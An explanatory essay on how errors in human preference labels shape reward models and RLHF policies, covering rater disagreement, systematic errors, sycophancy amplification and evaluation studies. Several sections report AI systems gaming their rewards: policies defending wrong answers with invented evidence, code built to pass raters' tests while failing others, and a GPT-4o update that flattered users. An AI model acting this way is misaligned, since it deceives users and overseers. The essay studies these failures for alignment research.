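Using the method for preference labels would require several raters per pair, each answering an extra question, but most public datasets have only one label per pair. The method also can't supply evidence that none of the raters has. If all 100 raters were unaware that the medicine had been withdrawn, their predictions wouldn't reveal it. Finally, the method assumes that there is a correct answer, so on questions of value, a surprisingly popular minority view may be no more correct than the majority view.

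### One reward for raters who differ

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) found in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters have different information or values and nobody records who chose what, a single reward model fitted to their labels ranks responses by Borda count. A response's Borda count here is its average share of wins against all the other responses.

The result follows from the training loss if raters compare every pair equally often and the model can give each response any score. When the loss is lowest, each response's predicted total wins across all its opponents equal its actual total. A response's predicted total rises with its score, so responses with more total wins get higher scores. The model can still be wrong about individual pairs.

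Suppose the dataset has three answers about the withdrawn medicine. A recommends it in clear prose, B warns against it, and C recommends it in poor prose. This time 60% of raters know about the withdrawal, and they rank B first, then A, then C. The other 40% rank A first, then C, then B. If nobody makes random mistakes, the labels and the fitted reward model look like this.

| Comparison | Share of raters choosing the first answer | Reward model's prediction |
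|---|---|---|
| B over A | 60% | 42% |
| B over C | 60% | 78% |
| A over C | 100% | 82% |

The majority is right on every pair, and 73% of single labels are right. Yet the reward model scores A about 0.31 above B, so best-of-N selection among these answers would pick A, which recommends the withdrawn medicine. A scores higher because everyone prefers it to C, which brings its win shares to a total of 1.4, against 1.2 for B. No single set of scores can reproduce all three shares, and the set that fits best wrongly ranks A above B, which is the most important comparison.

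Unlike random swaps, differences between raters can change the order of the scores. Here, the raters' choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula, because the uninformed 40% rank B last for a reason missing from the data. A developer who took a majority vote on each pair before training would get the right order.

But a majority vote isn't always safer. Suppose only 40% of raters know about the withdrawal, and C is a refusal to answer. From best to worst, the uninformed raters rank the answers A, B, C, and the informed raters rank them B, C, A. The majority chooses A over B, but B has the higher Borda count, again by 1.4 to 1.2. The comparisons with C help because the informed raters consider A worse than a refusal, which lowers A's count.

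The ranking of A and B therefore depends partly on which other answers the developer includes, even when no rater changes their opinion of A or B. If the developer drops C from the first example, only the direct comparison remains, and B wins it with 60%. In the second example, dropping C puts A ahead.

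## How a high average can hide a systematic error

Suppose two groups of raters compare the same pairs of responses, and each group chooses the better response 90% of the time. Raters in the first group read both responses and make mistakes at random on 10% of pairs. Raters in the second group always pick the longer response, which happens to be better in 90% of pairs.

A majority vote of five raters from the first group is right 99.1% of the time, because three of them are rarely wrong about the same pair. Raters from the second group all cast identical votes, so their majority is right 90% of the time, the same as a single rater, no matter how many are added.

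The two groups' labels also produce different reward models. Suppose the model has one weight for quality and another for length. The first group chooses the better response 90% of the time whether it is longer or shorter, so the best fit has a quality weight of ln 9, or 2.20, and a length weight of zero. For the second group, the quality weight is zero and the length weight keeps growing during training, because no finite reward difference fits unanimous choices.

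| Measure | Random slips | Always the longer response |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one rater | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement between two raters | 82% | 100% |
| Reward model's accuracy on held-out labels | 90% | 100% |
| Reward model's accuracy against the reference judgement | 100% | 90% |
| The same, where the shorter response is better | 100% | 0% |

A developer can compute only the second and third rows from the labels, and both wrongly favour the second group. Nine in ten of that group's labels are right, but only because the longer response is usually better, and the reward model learns to prefer longer responses. On new prompts where the longer response is better only half the time, its accuracy falls to 50%, while the first group's reward model still ranks every pair correctly.

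### Errors concentrated on one topic

A high average can hide a systematic error even when raters don't follow a single rule. Suppose a fifth of the pairs concern first aid, and many raters believe outdated advice, such as tilting the head back during a nosebleed. Raters overall choose the better response 30% of the time on these pairs and 80% of the time on all others. Their overall accuracy is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%.

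| Raters per pair | Overall | Other topics | First aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 80.0% | 30.0% |
| 5 | 78.6% | 94.2% | 16.3% |
| 25 | 80.3% | almost 100% | 1.7% |

Going from one rater to five raises overall accuracy by almost nine points but nearly halves accuracy on first aid. If the raters had been 70% accurate on every pair, five of them would have reached 83.7%, and accuracy would have improved on every topic, including first aid.

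A reward model trained on the individual labels learns the same pattern without any vote. It scores the better response higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, on other topics, but lower by 0.85 on first aid. It therefore ranks 80% of pairs correctly, a higher share than the raters do, but still gives the outdated first-aid advice the higher score.

### What keeps the error hidden

Raters can average 90% accuracy while being right slightly less than half the time on almost 20% of the pairs, if they are perfect on the others. The majority of a large panel would then be wrong on all of those pairs. If the same number of mistakes were spread evenly across the dataset, the majority would be right on every pair.

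Concentrated mistakes mislead a reward model only if it can distinguish the pairs where they occur. If it couldn't distinguish first-aid questions from others, it would fit the overall average of 70% everywhere and score the better response 0.85 higher on every pair, including those about first aid. A more capable reward model, which can distinguish the topics, learns the raters' mistake about first aid instead.

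A systematic error survives a majority vote only if most raters share it. Suppose there are five equally common topics, and each of five raters is always wrong on a different one and always right on the other four. Each rater is 80% accurate, but the majority is always right because four raters outvote the fifth on every topic. If all five raters are instead wrong on the same topic, each is still 80% accurate, but the majority is now right only 80% of the time.

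When a reward model relies on a cue such as length, the error is hardest to see if the cue rarely favors the worse response. Suppose the careful raters, who mislabel one pair in ten, judge a set in which the longer response is better in 99.9% of pairs. A reward model that has learned only length predicts 89.92% of their labels, compared with 90% for one that has learned quality. The average training loss differs by only about 0.002, so training only weakly favors the model that has learned quality, and a developer would need a very large test set to tell the two apart. If the longer response is better in only 90% of pairs, the length model predicts 82% of the labels and the quality model still predicts 90%, a difference that is easy to see.

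Finally, a test can't reveal the error if its labels come from the same raters or similar ones. In the length example, the worse reward model gets a perfect score on such a test. Cleanlab has a related weakness. It flags labels that are hard to predict, and the length rule makes every label easy to predict. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* reports that Cleanlab flagged only 3.58% of the HelpSteer dataset, but a low figure doesn't rule out systematic errors. The paper's own filtering method assumes that correct labels are more consistent with similar examples than wrong ones are. The paper acknowledges that this may fail when errors resemble genuine patterns.

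*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns social scientists who use labelled texts that labelling errors can bias their results even when accuracy and agreement are high. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that distressed raters are biased and expect the bias to be concentrated on certain prompts, which would make it hard to see in an overall average.

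### How many votes a panel is worth

The effective number of votes measures how much raters' errors overlap. If n raters make errors with an average correlation of ρ between any two of them, their combined votes are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. The formula comes from the variance of an average. With independent errors, averaging n votes divides the variance by n. Correlated errors cancel less, and the formula gives the number of independent votes that would have the same variance.

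When raters always pick the longer response, their errors have a correlation of 1, so five votes are worth one. In the first-aid example, raters vote independently on any given pair, but their errors still have a correlation of 0.19 across the dataset because the errors tend to occur on the same topic. Five such raters are worth 2.8 independent votes, and a panel of any size is worth at most 1/0.19, or about 5.3.

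The effective number doesn't show which way the errors point. In the first-aid example, a very large panel levels off at 80%, below what five independent raters would reach. A developer who knew only that the panel was worth about five votes would expect too much of it.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models from seven families. The results therefore don't measure overlap between people. The models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference judgement for each pair was the most common answer among 100 people.

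The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single judge at 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%, even allowing for some items being harder than others. When all nine judges gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

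Many of the shared errors were also of the same kind. On items that every judge got wrong, 51% of the confusions were wrongly reported contradictions, although contradictions made up only 16.5% of the reference answers. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Choosing one judge from each family didn't help either, perhaps because the best judges from different families tended to fail on the same difficult items.

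Kohli also tested the panel on 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, which is closer to preference labelling. The nine judges were equivalent to 1.99 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge. Judges can therefore be highly accurate and still share many of their errors.

Kohli's estimate for people is higher, at 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, but it is rough. It comes from drawing ten labels per item from the pooled human answers, as if the people were interchangeable. The reference was the most common human answer, so a mistake that most people made would have counted as correct. The estimate therefore can't measure how far preference raters share such mistakes.

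A related formula gives the error that remains however many judges vote. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, assume that a hidden score lies behind each judge's verdict, and that part of this score is common to all judges. If p is the accuracy of one judge and λ is the correlation between hidden scores, the error of an infinitely large majority is

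Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √λ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The λ here is a correlation between hidden scores, so it isn't interchangeable with the ρ in the previous formula. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on four tasks, including fact-checking and code review, and found an average λ of about 0.6 between models from different families. At p = 80% and λ = 0.6, an infinite panel would still be wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one judge.

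This remaining error is the share of cases in which most judges would be wrong, which is 20% in the first-aid example. More votes remove the rest of the error but not this part.

### Correct labels and the wrong reward

A reward model can also learn the wrong reason for a preference even when every label is correct. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tested this with simulated robots. A program used the true reward to compare recordings of the robots' behaviour, so the labels never favoured the worse one. The researchers trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons per task, then trained policies on the learned rewards.

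| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, most recorded movements brought the spoon to the mouth from the front, so moving it towards the back of the head usually also moved it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to give higher reward to movement in that direction, and the policy carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the head. In the reaching task, fast rotation of the arm was weakly correlated with high reward in the recordings, and the policy folded the arm and spun it.

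The test pairs came from the same kinds of behaviour as the training pairs, so they rarely distinguished the two explanations. Each reward model scored its own failing policy above one that did the task well, so poor policy training alone doesn't explain the failure. In the reaching task, the reward model scored the policy that spun the arm at 45.0 and the one trained on the true reward at 3.4.

Missing information had a similar effect. In another version of the feeding task, Tien and colleagues used correct labels that depended partly on what happened to the food, but hid the food from the reward model. The resulting policy moved the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded 4.0% of the time, compared with 97.3% when the reward model could observe the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food, so the task was still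 possible.

In HalfCheetah, a simulation of a running robot, the learned reward did roughly match the true one when there were at least 7,140 comparisons. The true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed, which was part of the reward model's input. Preferences about text usually depend on many properties at once, so HalfCheetah may be the less typical case.

The researchers then introduced labelling mistakes. One simulated rater chose according to the Bradley–Terry formula and got about 3% of labels wrong, mainly on close comparisons. They measured the distance between each learned reward and the true reward, where zero means the two are equivalent. In the feeding task, this distance depended on where they measured it.

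| Training labels | Distance on training behaviour | Distance on behaviour reached by the policy |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| About 3% wrong | 0.136 | 0.164 |

The reward trained on labels with mistakes was closer to the true reward on the training behaviour but further from it on the behaviour the policy later produced. A developer who checked only the training behaviour would have chosen the worse reward. The differences are small and averaged over three runs, so this is weaker evidence than the failures with correct labels. Larger reward models were also closer to the true reward than smaller ones on the training behaviour (0.210 compared with 0.233) but further from it on the policy's behaviour (0.707 compared with 0.598).

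These results complicate the claim that random errors average out. Tien and colleagues found that mistakes in the labels made policies much worse even where test accuracy stayed high, and that adding comparisons sometimes seemed to hurt when some labels were wrong. But their reward models were tiny compared with language models, and their policies moved far from the training data. The experiments show that a reward model can have high test accuracy and still be badly wrong, though they can't show how often this happens with text.

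### Random and systematic errors at the same rate

The most direct test would be to train two reward models with the same share of wrong labels, where the errors are random for one model and tied to a feature such as length for the other. Recent studies have made similar comparisons, but none of those described here makes this one on human preferences about text.

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) studied language models that learn from rewards they compute themselves, without human labels. At the same overall error rate, errors that depended on the model's own answers did substantially more harm than errors unrelated to them. Rewarding wrong answers was also much worse than failing to reward right ones, even when the total amount of error was equal. Average accuracy can't capture these differences because it counts every error the same way.

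*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tests labelling errors that depend on features of behaviour in simulated control tasks. With these errors, the leading method for coping with wrong labels performed significantly worse in some settings. Ordinary training, with no step to remove errors, did better than that method in most settings. This may be because a method designed for random errors discards correct labels that contradict a common mistake, but the result alone doesn't establish this.

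Some systematic errors are nearly harmless. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which programs, not raters, check a model's answers. In one, flawed tests for programming problems accepted some wrong solutions. This raised the rewards recorded during training but left accuracy on new problems unchanged, and the wrongly accepted solutions didn't become more common over 800 training steps. The review concludes that systematic errors behave much like random ones if the policy can't exploit them to get more reward. An error tied to length is more dangerous, since a policy can easily write longer responses.

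Other systematic errors in the same review did moderate damage. When researchers replaced correct reference answers with mistakes typical of the model, accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points at a 10% error rate and by 9.8 points at 100%.

Random errors in labels can also produce a systematic preference in the reward model. *Aligning to Illusions* swapped labels in HH-RLHF at random. As the share of swapped labels rose to 50%, where the labels contain no information about preference, the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.39. The reward model seems to have relied on length once the labels no longer provided a better signal.

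### Why moving the grades did little harm

In the strongest apparent counterexample, Afsharrad and colleagues moved grades by one step on a seven-point scale. Accuracy on RM-Bench stayed between 64.7% and 67.3% at every level of this noise, compared with 65.4% without it. They attribute this to the six cut-offs their reward model learns, which divide reward differences into seven ranges, one for each grade from "much worse" to "much better". If raters exaggerate and call every slight improvement a clear one, the cut-offs can move while the order of the responses stays the same.

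This isn't a good explanation, because the grades moved in random directions rather than a consistent one. The changes mostly cancelled out, so no kind of response gained from them. The test also used only the model with learned cut-offs, so it can't show how much the cut-offs contributed.

Suppose raters move every grade one step towards the longer response. A tie becomes a slight preference for the longer response, and a slight preference for the shorter one becomes a tie. No label reverses a preference, but every label favours the longer response more than it should. The reward model can fit this shift only by giving length a positive weight, because the cut-offs between grades are the same for all pairs, whichever response is longer.

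### Accuracy where cue and quality conflict

A developer can find this kind of error by splitting the pairs by whether the cue points towards the better response. The table uses the earlier dataset, in which the longer response is better in 90% of pairs, and adds a third group of raters who consider both quality and length.

| Raters | Longer response is better | Shorter response is better | Overall | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
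|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips | 90% | 90% | 90% | 2.20 | 0 |
| Quality and length | 95% | 45% | 90% | 1.37 | 1.57 |
| Always the longer response | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0 | no finite value |

The weights in the middle row follow from the two accuracies. When the longer response is better, quality and length both raise its score, so the two weights must add up to ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. When the shorter response is better, length counts against it, so the quality weight minus the length weight must equal ln(0.45/0.55), or −0.20. These raters care about quality, but a reward model trained on their labels scores the longer response higher whenever the shorter one is better.

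RM-Bench makes a similar division, using right and wrong answers written in plainer and more elaborate styles. The right answer is more elaborate in its "easy" pairs, the wrong answer is more elaborate in its "hard" pairs, and both have the same style in its "normal" pairs. When Afsharrad and colleagues trained their model on unaltered HelpSteer2 labels, its accuracy was 86.2% on easy pairs, 68.1% on normal pairs and 41.8% on hard pairs. The average of 65.4% hides that the model usually preferred the wrong answer when that answer was more elaborate. When they replaced half the labels at random, the average fell by only 2.5 points, but accuracy on hard pairs fell by 7.2.

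A reward model can score low on conflicting pairs even if raters don't follow the cue. It may have learned the cue from correct labels, as in the robot experiments, so a developer should also check the raters' own labels on these pairs. Conflicting pairs may also be harder for other reasons. Pairs of equally good responses that differ only in the cue help show whether raters follow it, because raters who ignore the cue should split about evenly.

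These checks need a reference judgement from outside the labelling process and enough conflicting pairs. A random sample of 500 pairs from the dataset above contains about 50 in which the shorter response is better. With 50 pairs, the standard error on an accuracy of 45% is seven percentage points, which is too large to tell whether raters are doing worse than chance. Deliberately selecting 500 conflicting pairs reduces the standard error to about two points.

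Measuring accuracy by topic would reveal the first-aid error, and so would comparing single labels with majority votes within each topic. Dividing pairs by length would not, because the error is unrelated to length. Adding raters to a majority vote should raise accuracy wherever their errors are random. On first aid, accuracy falls from 30% with one rater to 16.3% with a majority vote of five, which shows that most raters share the mistake.

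## What training against the reward does to the remaining errors

A reward model that ranks 99.8% of pairs correctly can still lead to bad responses. Developers use it to find the highest-scoring responses, and a response can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it.

Suppose one response in 1,000 cites a convincing but invented study, and the reward model scores it above all others. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain such a response, so the error would barely affect accuracy on a test of random pairs. But if developers generate 16 responses and keep the one with the highest score, users see an invented study 1.6% of the time. With 100 responses this rises to 9.5%, and with 1,000 to 63%. The opposite error, underrating one excellent response in 1,000, does little harm because developers still keep a response that is nearly as good.

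Errors unrelated to quality also collect at the top. Suppose quality and scoring error vary independently across responses, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 16 responses then has an average score of 2.50, of which 1.25 is quality and 1.25 is error. Selecting by quality itself would have given 1.77. In general, the real share of the apparent gain is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

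Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) use this model to relate accuracy to policy quality in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They call the shortfall the regressional Goodhart effect, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Under these assumptions, a reward model whose errors have the same variance as true quality is right on 75% of pairs, and half of the apparent gain is real. Quality still rises as N increases, but more slowly than the score.

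Reward over-optimisation is worse, because beyond some point quality falls while the score keeps rising. This can happen when the largest errors are on poor responses, as with the invented study. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports over-optimisation with many reward models when selecting from up to 32 candidate programs on MBPP Plus, a set of programming problems.

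### The covariance theorem

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* which behaviours become more common during training. They study sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief, but the mathematics applies to any behaviour.

They start from the usual RLHF objective, which rewards high scores and penalises drift from the starting model. The policy that maximises it has a simple form. It takes the starting model's probability for each response, multiplies it by exp(η × r), and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

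π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(η × r(y)) / Z

Z is the average of exp(η × r) over the starting model's responses. Now let g be 1 if a response agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects the user. The average of g is the share of responses that agree, and training changes it by

change in g = Cov(g, exp(η × r)) / Z

where the covariance is also taken over the starting model's responses. Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when agreeing responses carry a larger average weight exp(η × r) than correcting ones. For a yes-or-no behaviour the formula becomes

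change in g = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the share of the starting model's responses that agree with false beliefs, m₁ is the average weight of those responses, and m₀ is the average weight of the rest. If p is zero, training has no such responses to amplify.

When optimisation is weak, the weights can be replaced by the rewards themselves:

change in g ≈ η × p(1 − p) × (mean reward of agreeing responses − mean reward of correcting responses)

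This approximation can mislead when optimisation is strong, because exp(η × r) gives the highest scores more influence as η increases. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 90% of agreeing responses score 0 and the other 10% score 3. Corrections have the higher mean reward, 1 compared with 0.3. If the starting model agrees half the time, agreement falls to 45% at η = 0.5, but rises to 52% at η = 1 and 85% at η = 2. A developer who tested only the weakly optimised policy would conclude that training was reducing sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues construct the opposite case, in which stronger optimisation turns a rise in agreement into a fall.

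### A small lean in the labels

Suppose raters compare an agreeing response with a correcting one and choose the agreeing one 55% of the time. The reward gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. If the reward depends only on whether a response agrees or corrects, the odds that the policy agrees are the starting odds multiplied by (0.55/0.45)^η. The table shows the result for a starting model that agrees 20% of the time, both for these raters and for raters who choose the agreeing response 45% of the time.

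| Optimisation strength (η) | Raters choose agreement 55% of the time | Raters choose agreement 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 23% | 17% |
| 5 | 41% | 8% |
| 10 | 65% | 3% |
| 20 | 93% | 0.5% |

Training amplifies a correct majority as readily as a mistaken one, which supports the view that labels only have to be mostly right. The two groups of raters differ by only ten percentage points in accuracy on these pairs, which changes aggregate accuracy by half a point if 5% of a dataset's pairs involve a false belief. But at η = 10, the policy agrees with false beliefs 65% of the time with the less accurate group's labels and 3% of the time with the other group's.

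The example is simplified, since real rewards depend on much more than agreement. Other differences in score don't change the 65% if they are unrelated to agreement, because they multiply m₁ and m₀ by the same factor. This result holds only for the exact optimum, and real training may stop well short of it.

Best-of-N selection works differently because it uses only the order of the scores. Let U be the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than a given response. The chance that this response beats N − 1 others is U^(N − 1), and Shapira and colleagues show that

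change in g = N × Cov(g, U^(N − 1))

If only agreement affects the score, an agreeing response wins whenever the candidates include one, however small the gap. With 16 candidates, the selected response agrees 97% of the time. If scores also vary for unrelated reasons with a standard deviation of 1, a gap of 0.20 rarely decides the winner, and the selected response agrees only about 26% of the time. How much harm a small bias does therefore depends on the optimisation method and on what else affects the reward model's scores.

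### From the raters' choices to the reward gap

The theorem takes the reward as given. To connect the reward to the labels, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, which contain one agreeing and one correcting response. For each pair, they convert the probability P that raters choose the agreeing response to log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)). They measure rater bias by averaging these log-odds over mixed pairs. If raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and labels are unlimited, this average equals the gap in mean reward.

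Agreeing responses can win most comparisons against corrections and still have a lower mean reward. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10%, which are absurdly flattering, win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of these comparisons, but its average log-odds of winning are −0.09, so corrections have a slightly higher mean reward, because the flattering responses lose by a wide margin and the others win by a narrow one.

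If the choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward gap can have the opposite sign from the bias. In the paper's example, which has four responses, the bias towards agreement is 0.316 and the reward gap is −0.066. A theorem guarantees that the signs match if the reward model predicts the mixed pairs closely enough, but the requirement is strict. When all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the bias is 0.20, the average prediction error must be below 1.8 percentage points to guarantee a positive gap.

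Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder or because they share the user's mistake. If they share the mistake, people who rate answers to their own questions should be more biased than independent raters. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but don't test it.

### Rewards for agreement in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions and added a remark from a simulated user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure." A language model answered each question 64 times when instructed to support the user and 64 times when instructed to be accurate. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, scored the responses. Agreeing responses had the higher mean score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The rate was similar for the smallest reward model, with about 0.4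 billion parameters, and the largest, with 7 billion.

These reward models therefore favoured the correction on most prompts, and their average preference would look sound. The exact rate is uncertain because the researchers didn't control for the tone and length of the responses, which the two sets of instructions may also have changed, and because some prompts contained no false belief. In one template the user suggests the correct answer, and one example prompt asks for the model's favourite colour.

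The researchers next applied best-of-N selection to responses from a different model, which had received no instruction to agree or disagree. As N grew, the selected response agreed more often on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement, and less often on the other prompts. The theorem predicts the direction of both changes. The useful finding is that a gap measured on one model's responses carried over to another's. But the experiment starts with trained reward models and doesn't measure bias in the labels used to train them, so the claim that bias passes from raters to the reward rests on the mathematics.

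The paper also proposes a correction, which subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief:

λ = max(0, (1/η) × ln(m₁/m₀))

In the 55–45 example, λ is 0.20, and the correction keeps agreement from rising above the original 20% but doesn't reduce it. Of all policies that agree no more often than the starting model, the resulting policy is the closest to the one ordinary training would produce, by a standard measure of distance between probability distributions. The correction also requires a detector for both agreement and false beliefs, and someone has to know which beliefs are false. A policy trained against an imperfect detector could learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues don't test the correction, though they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N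 selection.

### Does accuracy predict the quality of the policy?

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on held-out labels, because training a policy with every candidate takes a lot of compute. Two studies from 2024 tested this practice, and their findings seem to conflict.

Wen, Lou and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same data, each with a different share of its labels flipped at random. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and used the others to train policies or select responses. They then measured how much of the attainable gain in true reward each policy achieved. A reward model's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this measure under best-of-N selection, and 0.61 under PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, run without a penalty for drift.

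Policies trained on equally accurate reward models could still differ widely. In one comparison, the reward models all agreed with the "true" one on roughly 70 to 80% of pairs. There was hardly any over-optimisation when the true reward came from the model trained on unaltered labels. When it came from the model trained with 15% of labels flipped, training against nearly every other reward model eventually led to a clear fall in true reward. The researchers conclude that accuracy alone is an inadequate guide to how a policy will turn out. Calibration, the match between a reward model's confidence and its accuracy, was a far worse guide, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06.

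Frick and colleagues compared nine public reward models. Each one scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and the researchers used its scores to form pairs of chosen and rejected responses. They trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each set of pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 votes between the resulting policies without knowing which was which.

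Of the measures tried on earlier human votes, accuracy best predicted the results of training against a reward model, and the benchmark's correlation with those results reached 0.77. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories was a better predictor than its average accuracy, with a correlation of up to 0.80. A possible explanation is that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. Among these strong reward models, RewardBench performance correlated negatively with the results of training.

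The conclusions are compatible, since a measure can be the best available and still be inadequate alone, and correlations of 0.75 and 0.77 are nearly the same. With only nine reward models, the uncertainty around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers had many combinations of measures and categories to choose from. The designs also differ in ways that could affect how well accuracy performs:

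| | Wen, Lou and colleagues | Frick and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models | Ten, from the same data with random label flips | Nine public models from different developers |
| Optimisation | Best-of-N and PPO | DPO on responses written beforehand |
| Standard of quality | Another reward model | Votes by Chatbot Arena users |

Under PPO, the reward model scores each new response the policy writes, so over many rounds the policy can learn which responses score too highly. In the DPO experiment, the reward models scored only the starting model's responses. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may be more prone to over-optimisation. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found a similar split on a newer benchmark, whose scores correlated well with best-of-N results but poorly with PPO results. Under PPO, every reward model scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced a similarly good policy. The strongest effect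 came from starting the reward model from a different base model than the policy, in which case even high-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy.

The DPO study also used Chatbot Arena votes both to measure accuracy and to judge the policies, so any bias the voters share could have inflated the correlation. Adjusting the final results for style lowered the correlations with human votes slightly, so style explains only a little of the result. The correlations with tests of factual or mathematical correctness stayed the same.

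High accuracy also didn't guarantee any improvement. Four of the nine policies were rated slightly below the starting model, though by no more than the margin of error. The best was rated 38 points above it, enough to win about 55% of votes against it. One developer's 20-billion-parameter reward model averaged 0.63 on tests of correctness, compared with 0.60 for the same developer's 7-billion-parameter model, but produced a policy rated 31 points lower.

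Wen, Lou and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Fluri and colleagues (2024), whose title states that low training error does not guarantee low regret, meaning a small loss of true reward. The formula for the optimal policy shows how this can happen. Suppose 0.1% of the starting model's responses are harmful and the reward model scores them 10 points above the rest, which all score the same. The training data might contain so few of them that they would barely affect the average loss. At η = 1, the harmful responses would make up 96% of the optimal policy's responses.

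### Raters become less accurate as the policy improves its score

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes mistakes harder for people to notice. In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and raters had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. The researchers had correct answers for both tasks and paid raters more for correct verdicts.

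For the question task, they used two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's verdicts on similar arguments, given without a time limit. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available tests. A pilot study had shown that raters usually checked programs with two or three simple tests.

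| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate before and after training | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, untimed verdicts | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

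The policies' correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. For a fair comparison, the last column includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. After training, the question-answering models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the raters' tests but failed others.

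An error rate measured before training therefore didn't apply to the same raters afterwards. In the second row, raters did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. A developer who measured label accuracy on the starting model's responses would have overestimated it for the trained policy's responses.

The time limit was severe, since the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which take around 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed. Yet the reward model trained on untimed verdicts led to the largest rise in errors, so giving the original raters more time didn't prevent the problem. The programming result is weaker evidence about learned rewards, because the researchers deliberately built the raters' habit into the reward. Both policies also began from models of about 7 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards.

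The increase in accepted errors resembles deceptive inflation, in which a policy looks better to the rater than it is. No one trained these models to mislead, and a method that had detected deliberately planted misbehaviour almost perfectly did no better than chance on their misleading outputs.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's earlier explanation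 that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The ratings were often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users were rating replies to their own messages, which is where Shapira and colleagues expect the strongest bias towards agreement. The other changes involved memory and fresher information, among other things. OpenAI published no experiment that separated the effects of the different changes, so the case is consistent with the theory but doesn't confirm it.

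The tests before release did not detect the problem. As with InstructGPT, people's judgement was both a training signal and a measure of success. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the update because the users had responded well.

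### Errors that a policy cannot exploit

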